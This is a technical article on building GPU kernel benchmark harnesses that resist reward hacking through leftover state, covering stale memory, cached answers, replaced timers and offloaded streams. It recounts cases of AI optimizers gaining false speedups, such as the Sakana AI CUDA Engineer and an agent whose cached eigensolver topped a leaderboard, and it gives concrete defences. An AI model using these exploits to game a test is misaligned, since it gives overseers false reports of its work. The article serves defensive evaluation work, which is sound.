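# Building evaluation harnesses that optimizers cannot exploit through leftover state

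## What a harness measures and what the submitted code can reach

An evaluation harness is a program that runs a piece of submitted code, called the candidate, checks that its output is correct and measures its speed. Programming contests use harnesses to rank entrants, database vendors use them to compare products, and several research groups now use them to score AI systems that write code for graphics processors (GPUs). The optimizer is the person, search program or AI agent that changes the candidate to raise its measured score.

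A harness can report a large speedup for code that does no useful work. This is called reward hacking: an optimizer raises the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Many cases depend on leftover state, which is anything that survives from one step of an evaluation to a later one, such as memory contents, caches, files or changed functions. For example, a candidate that returns an answer left in memory by an earlier computation will pass a correctness check very quickly.

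### The evaluation loop

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks that test whether language models can write fast GPU kernels, which are functions that run in parallel on a GPU. Each task is a short program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the optimizer has to replace it with a faster program that gives the same results. One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The harness uses the PyTorch program both as the reference, whose output defines the right answer, and as the baseline, whose running time it divides by the candidate's to get a speedup.

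The original protocol runs in this order:

1. The harness generates random input tensors (arrays of numbers). The task fixes their shapes, so only the values vary.
2. It runs the reference on those inputs and collects the output.
3. It runs the candidate on the same inputs.
4. It compares the two outputs. The candidate has to pass on five sets of inputs.
5. It makes three untimed warm-up calls, so that one-off costs do not count.
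6. It times 100 further calls and takes the mean, for the candidate and for the baseline.
7. It divides the baseline's mean time by the candidate's. A baseline of 2 milliseconds and a candidate of 1 millisecond give a speedup of 2.

The comparison in step 4 cannot require exact equality, because a different order of additions changes the last digits of a floating-point sum. It needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as correct. *KernelBench*, the launch post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, sets both the absolute tolerance (atol) and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.01. In the usual form of this test, a candidate value c passes against a reference value r when |c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|. The post calls this threshold generous because it leaves room for changes of precision and alternative algorithms.

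KernelBench uses these results to compute a score called fast_p, the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup exceeds p. With p = 0 the score is the correctness rate, and with p = 1 it is the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is correct and faster than PyTorch.

Other harnesses keep the order, but some change the constants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a version of *KernelBench* with the same defaults of five correctness trials and 100 timing trials. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes ten warm-up calls and 100 measured ones. NVIDIA's benchmark, which Lin, Modi and colleagues describe in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), makes ten warm-up calls and 50 timed ones in each of three trials, and adds several precautions between the calls.

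### How a GPU runs the work

The harness runs on the CPU and gives the GPU work by launching kernels. The *Asynchronous Execution* chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide explains that a kernel launch returns immediately, usually before the GPU has finished the work and possibly before it has started. A harness that reads the CPU's clock, launches a kernel and reads the clock again therefore measures little more than the launch. To time the work itself, it must synchronize, which makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017) warns that time measurements without synchronization are not accurate.

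The GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Operations in one stream run in the order the program queued them. Operations in different streams can run at the same time and in any order, unless the program makes one stream wait for another. KernelBench times kernels with events, markers that a program places in a stream and that record a timestamp when they reach the front of the queue. Two events around a kernel measure its duration accurately if the kernel is in the same stream. If a candidate sends its real work to a second stream, the first can be empty, and the two timestamps are then close together. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports that the research organisation METR, which had adapted KernelBench for its own study of AI agents, dropped 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them without explicit synchronization.

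Submitted code can also reach data left in GPU memory. Allocating memory through the GPU's driver is slow, and freeing it is slower still, because the CPU must then wait for every stream to finish. PyTorch avoids both delays with a caching allocator, which keeps freed blocks and reuses them for later requests. In the forum thread *Why GPU memory allocations are associated with the cuda stream?* a PyTorch contributor explains that operations in a stream run in sequence, so the allocator can reuse a block in the same stream immediately, even if an earlier kernel has yet to run. This ordering prevents a kernel from overwriting data another still needs, but it doesn't clear the block. A program that requests uninitialized memory may therefore get a block that still holds old data, which in an evaluation loop can be the reference's answer.

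GPUs also have hardware caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. The largest on the chip is the L2 cache. If a harness makes 100 calls on the same inputs, the later calls may read their data from the cache and run faster than a first call would in real use. This can happen even when the candidate contains no code to exploit the cache. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for running language models, offers a timing function that by default starts from a cold L2 cache. The harness of Lin and colleagues overwrites a 256-megabyte buffer before every timed call for the same purpose.

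Finally, each launch adds a fixed amount of time, which can make up most of the measurement on very short tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* acknowledges that dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds on an H100 GPU, so the measured time was a poor indicator of kernel quality. The maintainers enlarged the tasks, and one that applies a simple function (ReLU) to every number in a tensor went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

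### What the two measurements leave open

A speedup figure is a claim that the submitted code computed the answer for a given input, to the promised precision, within the timed region. The timed region is the period between the harness starting the clock and stopping it. As evidence for this claim, the loop above provides only the clock readings and the fact that the outputs agreed within the tolerance on five inputs.

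The claim does not follow from these observations. A candidate can do no arithmetic and return a freshly allocated block of memory that still holds the reference's answer. The outputs then match exactly, and the measured time is correctly close to zero because the candidate did almost nothing, but the claim is false. To infer the claim from the observations, a harness designer has to add at least five premises, each of which can fail on its own.

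The first premise is that the candidate itself computed the compared output, during that call and from that input. Stale output breaks this premise because it is a correct-looking result that an earlier computation left in memory. Memoization also breaks it, because the candidate stores an answer and returns it when the same input comes again.

The timed calls must also do the same work as the checked calls. KernelBench checks outputs in one phase and measures time in another, so a candidate can do the full computation during the check and less during timing. Lin and colleagues saw AI agents produce such candidates. One way to prevent this is to time the kernel inside a program that depends on its results. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a real AI framework, where later computation uses the outputs over thousands of calls and a wrong output soon reduces the whole model's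 accuracy.

The timed region must include all of the candidate's work. The timer does not measure work that the candidate did before timing began, runs on another stream or thread, or defers until somebody reads the result.

A fourth premise, easy to overlook because it is about the harness itself, is that the clock, the comparison, the reference and the baseline are still the ones its designer wrote. In KernelBench the candidate is Python code running alongside them, and Python lets one part of a program replace functions in another. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that a candidate can replace the timer their KernelBench setup used with one that always returns zero, which yields an infinite speedup for any kernel. Because the speedup is a ratio, slowing the baseline also raises it.

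The last premise is that the test inputs and tolerance are enough to establish what the score is meant to measure. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a tensor of zeros passes any task whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR removed such tasks from its version of the benchmark, along with tasks whose outputs hardly change from one random input to the next. Some of these tasks reduce algebraically to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax, which is constant because a softmax always sums to one. A candidate that returns the constant is mathematically correct and breaks no rule, but its result is no evidence of skill at writing kernels.

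Some newer benchmarks specify the premises that earlier ones left unstated. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for neural processing units, awards performance credit only when the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured running time to the candidate. KernelBench's original loop partly validated the output and attributed the running time to the candidate without checking.

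### Where leftover state can live

Most of the failures above require leftover state, though the softmax example does not. That state can remain in places other than memory.

| Place | What survives | How it can affect the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory | Outputs and intermediate results of the reference or of an earlier call | The candidate returns a stale output |
| The allocator | Freed blocks and their addresses | A new tensor receives an old block, or a repeated address tells the candidate that an input has come back |
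| Process globals | Dictionaries, object attributes, a model's hidden state | A later call returns an earlier answer |
| Streams and recorded GPU work | Operations still waiting in a queue, or a recording that replays without doing the computation | Work escapes the timed region |
| Files | Saved results, compiled code | An answer outlives the process that computed it |
| Hardware caches | Recently used data | Repeated calls run faster than a first call |
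| Library functions | A replaced timer or comparison | The harness records a false time or a false pass |
| Clock speed and temperature | The GPU's condition after the preceding load | Identical code gets a different time |

The effect in the bottom row occurs even when nobody is trying to cheat. A GPU changes its clock frequency with load and heat, so the second program runs under conditions left by the first. Lin and colleagues lock the frequency, at 1,500 megahertz on NVIDIA's B200, to make runs comparable.

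The loop depends on some state left over from earlier calls, so a designer cannot wipe everything between calls. The three untimed warm-up calls leave behind compiled GPU code and allocated memory, which the harness keeps on purpose. The designer therefore has to decide which state may survive and check that nothing else does. This is harder because the reference can also carry state. Several of KernelBench's original tasks were recurrent networks that kept a hidden state inside the model between calls. METR rewrote them to take the state as an input, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later made the same change in the official version. Running the candidate in its own process clears globals and replaced functions when the process ends, but any files it wrote remain.

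### Bugs, blind search and optimizers that read the harness

The same flaw in a harness can let through a mistake, a chance result of search or a deliberate attack. It matters which of these the designer expects, because some are much more likely than others to get through.

Accidental bugs put the least pressure on a harness. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Ouyang and colleagues had to rely on testing. To see whether five random inputs were enough, they ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every test in both rounds, and nineteen gave wrong values every time. The rest had outputs of the wrong shape, crashed or did not compile. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. Five inputs therefore look ample for code that is simply right or simply broken, but the experiment did not cover code selected for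 passing five inputs.

A bug can also produce a false speedup, which may look just like cheating from outside. METR found that one of its agents' solutions was "way too fast" and attributed this to an uninitialized allocation that had received the memory block holding the correct answer. This could have happened without the agent planning it. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how AI agents write GPU kernels for scientific computing, classifies defects by effect rather than intent. Its auditors count a defect as reward hacking only if it gains speed or score, for instance by moving work out of the timed phases. They class a defect that merely makes outputs wrong as a correctness bug. This distinction is more useful to a harness designer than one based on intent, because a harness can measure only the effect.

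Accidental exploits that a designer could ignore in a single submission become likely in a blind search, where the optimizer proposes many candidates, receives a score for each and builds on those that scored well. If one candidate in a hundred exploits some flaw by accident, the chance of at least one exploit is 1% for a single attempt and about 95% for 300, the number of attempts METR's agent made per problem with most models. The exploit is also likely to win, because code that skips the work is usually faster than code that does it, and the search will then build on it in the next round.

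*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of this kind on 200 KernelBench tasks. The system shows a language model up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones. The average speedup was 3.13x. On closer inspection, the Sakana AI team found kernels with false speedups of 50x to 120x that had passed KernelBench's checks. After the team excluded all contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49x. Excluding whole tasks also changes which tasks are averaged, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone. The search produced the false speedups while optimizing for its score, with no instruction to look for loopholes.

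An optimizer that has read the harness can look for exploits deliberately instead of relying on luck. Zhong and colleagues told language models to attack KernelBench, giving some of them access to the checking code and showing others only the task. On a task that averages values over a three-dimensional grid, two attempts with access to the code exploited the fact that speedup is a ratio. They left their own kernel alone and made the reference do extra work before each timed call, for a reported speedup of 93,862. None of the 49 attempts without the code found this exploit, although it does not strictly require access. The paper does not report how many attempts on this task had access, so the success rates cannot be compared. Still, models told to cheat missed the exploit 49 times, so a clean record under blind testing is weak evidence that a harness is secure.

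A defence that works at one of these levels can fail at the next because it often only makes an exploit unlikely. That is enough against bugs, which arise at random and one at a time. A search makes hundreds or thousands of attempts and keeps and copies the rare success, so the defence has to hold up over all of them. The probability hardly matters once an optimizer can read the harness code, because it can go straight to the missing check. For example, if the harness verifies that one timing function is unchanged, a bug will never trigger the check and a search seldom will, but an optimizer that reads the code can look for another function that the harness doesn't check.

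Defences carry over better from attackers that can read the code to optimizers that cannot. Zhong and colleagues expect the real optimizer to see only the task, but they build their defences against attackers that can read the code. They reason that such a patch removes the underlying weakness, however an optimizer would have found it. The patched KernelBench harness also held against stronger models that could not read it. What an optimizer can see varies in practice, from full access to the tests during development to only a pass or fail at the end, and KernelBench's source code is public. The precaution may therefore be worthwhile even if it seems excessive to designers who know that their optimizer is a search program.

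## Old results left in memory

A candidate can return a stale output just by allocating memory in the ordinary way, so this fault occurs by accident as well as in deliberate attacks.

### How a kernel that computes nothing passes

Suppose the task is to double every number in an array, the input is [1, 2, 3, 4], and the harness runs the reference first.

1. The reference requests a block of GPU memory for its output and writes [2, 4, 6, 8] there.
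2. The harness copies this answer to CPU memory for the later comparison and releases the GPU block. The allocator marks the block as free but leaves the numbers in place.
3. The candidate requests uninitialized memory of the same size. PyTorch's function for this, torch.empty, reserves memory without writing to it.
4. The allocator returns the block it has just got back, because the size and the stream match.
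5. The candidate returns the block without launching any kernel. The harness reads [2, 4, 6, 8] and records an exact match.

The sequence depends on step 2, because the allocator will not reuse a block that a tensor still occupies. A harness that keeps the reference's output on the GPU avoids this exact sequence, but it may still be exposed. The reference can leave a second copy of its answer in a temporary block, for instance when its last operation copies the result into a different layout.

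Random inputs don't stop a candidate from reusing the reference's output if the harness runs the reference on each input just before the candidate, because the right answer for that input is still in memory. A stricter tolerance doesn't help either, because the stale output matches exactly.

A kernel that does only part of the work benefits in the same way. The table compares a kernel that writes nothing with one that writes only the first two elements, for different old contents of the block.

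| Old contents of the block | Kernel that writes nothing | Kernel that writes the first half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 4, 6, 8], the reference's answer | [2, 4, 6, 8], passes | [2, 4, 6, 8], passes |
| [10, 2, 0, 4], the answer to another input | [10, 2, 0, 4], fails | [2, 4, 0, 4], fails |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0, 0], fails | [2, 4, 0, 0], fails |

Let f(x, m) be the candidate's output on input x when its memory starts out holding m, and let r(x) be the reference's answer. A correct candidate gives f(x, m) ≈ r(x) for every m. The kernel that writes nothing has f(x, m) = m, so it passes the sequence above, which tests only m = r(x). A harness can prevent this false pass by changing m or by limiting which old values the candidate can reach.

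Partial writes are also a common bug. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) tests benchmark checkers by planting small faults in GPU kernels, several of which leave the end of the output unwritten. One fault rounds a division down instead of up. A kernel that handles 1,000 elements in chunks of 256 needs four chunks, but rounding down gives three, which leaves the last 232 elements unwritten. With 1,024 elements, both roundings give four, so the fault has no effect. A harness needs to test sizes that aren't multiples of 256 to trigger this fault, and even then the kernel passes if the unwritten memory still holds the reference's answer.

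### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case involves a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented on 20 February 2025. It translates PyTorch programs into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code, and then speeds them up by evolutionary search. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. It also reported speedups of 50x or more for a few operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

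Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had already thrown out some early results because its system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The team also checked its top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs. Such a check cannot expose a stale output if the reference runs just before the candidate on every input.

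The fault came to light when a Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels. The company's paper credits this user with helping to identify "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let the system avoid the correctness check. This happened in "a small percentage of cases" according to the paper, and in "a number of cases" according to the public statement that Halfacree quotes. Neither phrase gives a count or explains the mechanism, but the discarded early results suggest that stale outputs are the likely mechanism.

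In the statement, Sakana AI apologized, promised a revised paper and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had made the harness more robust to eliminate "many" of the loopholes. By then it had released a dataset of more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and had suggested using them to train other models. Any false passes in that dataset could therefore have become training examples.

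In their revised paper from September 2025, Lange and colleagues count a kernel as correct only if it passes with different input sizes, initial weights and random seeds. They also tighten both tolerances from KernelBench's 0.01 to 0.00001. These tests catch kernels that work in only one configuration, but they would not by themselves stop a kernel from passing with stale outputs, because a reference that runs first leaves an exact answer in memory for every size and seed.

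The lower average speedup in the revised paper doesn't measure the effect of the memory exploit either. It comes from new runs, and the team excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them because the PyTorch baseline does needless work. In one of these, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, it is enough to scale each row by one number. The baseline doesn't use this shortcut, and the revised paper lists a kernel that is 51x faster. A weak baseline alone can therefore produce at least one of the headline results of February 2025.

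### Running the candidate first

KernelBench had the same fault. In its post on version 0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common forms of reward hacking. The lab explains that the evaluation code read the candidate's output from memory the reference had used.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report a version of this problem in *Kevin*. They found it while training a language model to write GPU kernels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that score well. KernelBench's harness ran the reference immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output reused the reference's output tensor, which still held the correct results. A kernel that computed only part of the output correctly could therefore pass.

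This flaw does more damage in training than in a one-off test. In Kevin's training, a correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect kernel scores 0. A kernel that writes only half of the output in half of the baseline's time should score 0, but if correct results left in memory fill the other half, it scores 2.3. Baronio and colleagues observed with other exploits that when a model cannot yet write correct kernels, hacked kernels may be the only ones that score above 0, and training then reinforces them disproportionately.

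Their fix was to run the candidate before the reference. When the candidate requests memory, the reference has not yet computed the answer to the current input. The memory may hold the answer to the previous input, but with fresh random inputs that answer is usually wrong.

The new order adds no overhead, but it doesn't cover every case. If the harness has already run the reference on the same input, for example to time the baseline, the answer is already in memory. Tasks whose output hardly changes between inputs also remain exposed, because the previous answer is close enough to pass.

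A candidate can also return old results in the timing phase, where the harness may call it 100 times on one input. It can compute the answer once, release the block of memory that holds it, then get the same block back on later calls and return it without writing to it. This works whether the reference runs before or after the candidate, because the stale output is the candidate's own.

A candidate that runs first can also alter the reference's input. In the doubling task, it could overwrite the input with zeros and return zeros. If the reference then reads the same array, it also returns zeros, and the wrong answer passes. The harness therefore has to give the candidate its own copy of the input and keep the original where the candidate cannot change it. Lin and colleagues already clone inputs as part of their defence against candidates that return cached outputs.

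### Keeping the answer out of reach

A harness that runs the reference first can keep the reference's output allocated on the GPU until the comparison is over, so that the allocator cannot reuse that memory for the candidate. The harness should also check that the two outputs occupy different memory. If they overlap completely, the harness compares a block with itself, and any candidate passes regardless of what it writes.

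Keeping the output alive stops the allocator from reusing its memory, but it doesn't protect temporary copies or stop code in the same process from reading or writing past the end of its own arrays. Some kernels do this by accident. *Racer* (2026), which uses symbolic equivalence checking to look for kernel bugs, found one kernel that reads past the end of its input and another that writes 4,096 results into an output with room for 64. A deliberate out-of-bounds read could reach the reference's answer even while the harness keeps it alive.

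Running the reference in a separate process keeps its answer out of the candidate's allocator. The harness can also wait until the candidate's process has ended before it computes the answers. Each new process takes time to set up the GPU, and the candidate's own earlier outputs still remain in its process. Memory may not be cleared when it passes from one process to another, unless the vendor guarantees it.

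A harness that also keeps the candidate's outputs allocated can catch a related fault. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a matrix multiplication kernel, with a recorded speedup of 4.04x, that returns the same block of memory on every call. If a program calls it twice and needs both results, the second call overwrites the first result. KernelBench's check passed this kernel because it compares each output before the next call. To catch the fault, a harness can save a copy of the first output, call the candidate on a different input and check that the first output has not changed.

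The same audit took kernels that had already been accepted once and ran them through both its own verifier and KernelBench's original check. KernelBench accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and the verifier accepted 14 that KernelBench rejected. With a much stricter tolerance for single-precision numbers, 1,263 of these disagreements remained, and the matrix multiplication passed at both tolerances. The counts cover many kinds of defect, so they don't show how common shared output memory is.

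### Filling memory before each call

A more direct defence is for the harness to overwrite the output memory before each call with a value that cannot be right, which programmers call poisoning the buffer. For floating-point outputs the usual choice is NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. Any comparison with NaN is false, so an element that the candidate never wrote fails at every tolerance. In the doubling task, the kernel that writes only the first half now returns [2, 4, NaN, NaN].

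Zeros are a poor fill value because zero is often the right answer. About half the outputs of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are zero when the inputs are random numbers centred on zero. Zeros also hide bugs in kernels that add to their output without first clearing it. *Racer* found this bug in a real library's kernel for summing an array, which reserves its output cell with `torch.empty` and then adds each partial sum to whatever is there. The result is correct if the cell happens to hold zero, but if it holds NaN, the sum is also NaN and the bug is obvious.

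Filling memory with NaN does not catch every error. Integers have no NaN, so a harness needs random or out-of-range values for them. CUDA's maximum function ignores a NaN and returns the other number, so a kernel that computes a running maximum from an uncleared cell would still give the right answer. A large positive number in the cell would expose the error. A candidate could also test its output block for NaN and do the full work only when it finds one. Varying the fill values between calls and including ordinary-looking random numbers is therefore safer. PyGPUBench's canary values, covered in a later section, are a related technique.

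The method is easiest to apply when the harness allocates the output and passes it to the candidate to fill. In KernelBench the candidate allocates its own output, so a designer cannot tell in advance which block the output will occupy. The harness can reserve blocks of the expected sizes, fill them and release them just before the call, but the allocator may still return a different block. If the task's specification allows it, the designer can change the interface so that the harness supplies the output memory.

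The harness must also fill the output buffer before timed calls, or a candidate can compute the correct result during the check and return old memory during timing. It must fill the buffer before starting the clock and check the output afterwards, at least on calls that the candidate cannot predict. Filling the buffer leaves part of it in the L2 cache, so the harness should then clear the cache if it is measuring cold-cache timings.

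Lin and colleagues instead use an allocator that shifts memory addresses by 256 bytes on every iteration, mainly so that a candidate cannot recognize an input by its address. If outputs come from the same buffer, an old answer also no longer lines up with the new output. But the old numbers stay in memory, so an output whose elements are all nearly equal would still match.

### Repeating the run

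Some harnesses call the candidate several times on the same input and compare the results. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits and tests a kernel, requires three runs to produce bit-identical results before it measures speed. The test is meant to catch race conditions, where the result depends on which thread finishes first.

Comparing repeated runs can also catch some kernels that read leftover data. Wafer, a company that evaluates GPU kernels written by language models, describes a kernel that used more shared memory, the small on-chip memory shared by a group of threads, than the hardware allowed. The kernel read whatever data was at the overflowed address, and that data changed between runs. A tolerance could have hidden the differences, so Wafer compares the runs bit for bit. It also makes PyTorch release its cached memory blocks between timing iterations,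 to reduce the chance that stale data stays the same and masks the fault. ROCm 7, the newer version of AMD's GPU software, rejects requests for too much shared memory before the kernel starts.

Running a kernel repeatedly is a weak test when memory still holds a correct answer from earlier. A kernel that writes nothing returns the same old block each time, so three runs will agree. The test is much stronger if the harness changes the old memory between runs, for example by filling it with NaN before one call and with random numbers before the next. A correct kernel still gives the same answer both times, but one that depends on the old contents usually doesn't.

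Requiring agreement in every bit makes some legitimate kernels fail. If threads add their partial sums in whatever order they finish, rounding can change the last digits from run to run. *AutoKernel* rejects these kernels on purpose. To allow them, a harness can compare the runs within a tolerance and use fill values far outside the range of plausible outputs, so that any dependence on old memory produces a large difference.

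### Hidden state in the tasks

All of these defences assume that the reference always gives the same output for the same input. KernelBench's original recurrent networks broke this assumption because their hidden state, a running summary of the sequence so far, could persist between calls.

Suppose the reference adds its input to a stored total, which starts at 0, and returns the new total. With an input of 3, it returns 3 on the first call and 6 on the second. A correct candidate that has already run three warm-up calls will then return a different total from a reference that has run once. A mismatch could therefore mean either that the candidate is wrong or that the harness called it a different number of times. A repeat test will reject both the candidate and the reference, since neither returns the same answer twice.

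In version 0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab made the state an explicit input and made all the recurrent tasks return the updated state as an output. It did the same with the cell state, a second quantity kept by LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. In the running-total example, the reference now receives the pair (3, 0) and returns 3, however often the harness calls it. The harness can also supply a new random state in each trial and compare the state that comes back.

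In February 2025, Lange and colleagues highlighted a 7.02x speedup on a recurrent network from the original benchmark. The figure comes from an earlier version of the task with a weaker correctness test, but the later change to the task doesn't show that the speedup was false.

Like recurrent networks, batch normalization updates state. This common layer rescales its inputs and keeps running averages of their mean and variance. *Racer* found a kernel that adds a small constant ε to the variance instead of subtracting it, so the variance is 2ε too high when the kernel updates the running average. A harness that compares only the rescaled output can miss this error, so it should also compare the running averages. That comparison needs a strict tolerance, because with PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001 the variance is off by only 0.00002.

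## Remembered answers

A candidate that uses memoization computes the right answer before the clock starts and stores it for reuse. The harness then times the lookup and reports it as the time of the calculation. A stale output, by contrast, is right only because of what a block of memory happened to contain.

Two defences from the previous section don't work against remembered answers. Filling the output memory with NaN doesn't erase the answer, because the candidate keeps it in other memory. Running the candidate first doesn't help either, because the candidate computed the answer itself.

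### What a candidate keeps between calls

Fast GPU code nearly always keeps something from one call to the next, such as compiled kernels or a workspace (the scratch memory a library needs during a computation). These can be reused for every input of the same shape and type, but the candidate still has to compute each answer. A stored answer applies only to one set of input values, and returning it skips the computation.

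To find a stored answer, the candidate needs a key, a property of the input that it can check quickly. The fastest keys to check are the input's address in GPU memory and the identity of the Python object that holds it. An address only identifies where the data is stored, so if the harness writes new numbers into the same block, the candidate returns the answer for the old ones.

While training a language model to speed up KernelBench tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that some of the generated code stored results by input address and reused them across evaluation batches. This code should have failed, since the new inputs had different answers, but in a few cases the old output was within the tolerance of the correct one.

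An address key is more dangerous when the harness also repeats the input. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels for FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark built from the workloads of language-model servers. Its harness reused the same input tensors on every iteration, so agents cached outputs by tensor identity. Early runs on one task showed speedups above 1,000x, while the final kernel for that task reached 92.68x. The size of the speedup alone would not have revealed the fault, because the final kernel for another task, which selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens of a sequence, was 1,101x faster than the PyTorch reference. Part of that gain comes from a legitimate shortcut: if a sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel can select them all without scoring any.

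A candidate can also compute its key from the input's content, for example by hashing some or all of the numbers. This takes more computation than reading an address, but the key stays the same wherever the data is in memory.

### The eigendecomposition entry

In July 2026, an entry that used a content key topped a leaderboard run by GPU MODE, a GPU programming community. Entries had to decompose batches of symmetric matrices, returning the eigenvectors Q and eigenvalues L of each matrix A. The leaderboard ranked them by the geometric mean of their times on 13 workloads, which ranged from twenty 32 × 32 matrices to eight 2,048 × 2,048 ones. The top entry's mean was 1.203 milliseconds, and the second-place entry's was 7.100.

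Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, explains that no eigendecomposition took place in the timed region. Twinkle is an AI agent, and it wrote this account of its own submission for the blog of the person it works for. It gives the harness's procedure in simplified form:

1. The harness generated a fixed list of inputs for each workload.
2. Before starting the clock, it passed a copy of each input to the candidate and checked the answers.
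3. The candidate made a key from the input's shape and 256 evenly spaced numbers. It found no match, so it ran a real solver and stored Q and L in a dictionary that lasted as long as the process.
4. The harness cleared the L2 cache, started the clock and passed in the same matrices again.
5. The candidate computed the same key and returned the stored Q and L.
6. The harness stopped the clock and checked the answers a second time.

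Every numerical check passed because the answers were correct. The checker tested, in double precision, whether AQ = Q diag(L), whether A = Q diag(L) Qᵀ and whether QᵀQ = I. None of these equations depends on when the candidate computed Q and L. The second check would have caught a kernel that did less work during timing and returned a wrong result, but here it confirmed the same correct result again.

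Clearing the L2 cache didn't remove the stored answers because the dictionary was in CPU memory and the tensors were in the GPU's main memory. It also didn't slow the candidate much, since the candidate returned references to those tensors without reading their contents. Twinkle had allowed about 900 MiB for stored answers. The eigenvectors for a batch of 640 matrices of size 512 × 512 take 640 MiB, so even that workload fitted.

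Most of the remaining 1.203 milliseconds was spent making the key and looking it up. The best version that solved every matrix inside the timed region took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. Twinkle calls that version stateless, but it also kept a library handle and workspaces for each batch and matrix size between calls. Unlike the cached answers, these would have worked for any matrices of the same size. By 13 July, GPU MODE's leaderboard no longer listed the cached entry, and the entrant's remaining accepted submission was in 27th place at 39.976 milliseconds.

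The cached version was also wrong as a general solver. A batch of 640 matrices of size 512 × 512 contains about 168 million numbers, and the key used 256 of them. Two different batches that match at those positions would get the same answer. The harness could not expose this error because it never included two such batches.

### Moving the input

A harness can clone the input before each call so that the candidate receives a new object. This usually defeats a cache keyed on object identity. It defeats a cache keyed on memory address only if the copy occupies a different block, and PyTorch's allocator may well reuse the old block if the harness has released the previous copy. Cloning does not affect a cache keyed on content. In the eigendecomposition case, the harness cloned its inputs for the untimed calls, and the cache still worked.

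Lin and colleagues' 256-byte shift guarantees that the address changes, and it needs less than 13 kilobytes of extra memory over 50 timed calls. But the numbers stay the same, so a content key still matches. They call this case semantic caching and rely on a language model to catch it by reading each submission's source code before the submission runs.

Reading the source code is a weak defence against stored answers. Twinkle points out that a candidate can keep them in compiled extensions, files, shared memory or retained GPU buffers as well as in Python variables. Instructions to the optimizer are weaker still. *CUDA-L1* prompts the model not to cache or reuse earlier results, which may make caching rarer but cannot stop it.

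A key doesn't always have to identify the input exactly. *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, by nataliakokoromyti, describes an exploit on a GPU MODE matrix multiplication task whose harness timed 15 calls together and divided by 15. The candidate solved all 15 problems in one launch and returned prepared tensors for the other 14 calls. An earlier proposal was to clone and shuffle the inputs, but the exploit could get around this by matching the new objects to the known problems by shape and updating its list of addresses. The candidate was spreading one computation over several calls instead of remembering old answers, so new input values alone would not have stopped it. The harness also has to check each output before it makes the next call.

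### A new input for every timed call

Twinkle proposes that each timed input must be new to the candidate and used in only one measured call. A cache keyed on content then never finds a match, but a cache keyed on address still can if a new input is stored at an old address. In that case, the candidate returns the answer to a different problem, so the harness must also check the outputs of the timed calls to detect the cache.

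| Defence | Cache with an address key | Cache with a content key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the L2 cache | Still works | Still works |
| Clone the input before each call | Works if the allocator reuses the block | Still works |
| Shift the address on every call | Finds no match | Still works |
| Use one secret input for all timed calls | Works if the address stays the same | Works from the second call on |
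| Use a new input for every call, without checking timed outputs | Can return wrong answers unnoticed | Finds no match |
| Use a new input for every call and check every timed output | Finds no match or fails the check | Finds no match |

A secret seed is not enough if the harness repeats the input it generates. Secrecy stops the candidate from preparing the answer in advance, but the candidate receives the input on the first timed call and can save the answer for later calls. Suppose the harness warms up on one matrix and then makes 100 timed calls on another, secret one. Using the times above as a rough guide, the first call takes 29.932 milliseconds and the other 99 take 1.203 each. The mean is 1.49 milliseconds, a false speedup of about 20x. The median would hide the slow first call completely.

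GPU MODE had already fixed this flaw in another task. *Fix Princeton cross-entropy replay exploit via phase-specific inputs* (Ammaar-Alam, 2026) describes a harness that used the same tensors for its warm-up and three timed phases. Only the last phase, which combined the forward and backward computations, counted towards the ranking. A candidate could compute its answers in the earlier phases and replay them in the ranked one. The fix draws a private set of seeds for each run and uses different inputs for each phase, with a new input for every iteration of the ranked phase. The baseline receives the same inputs as the candidate to keep the comparison fair.

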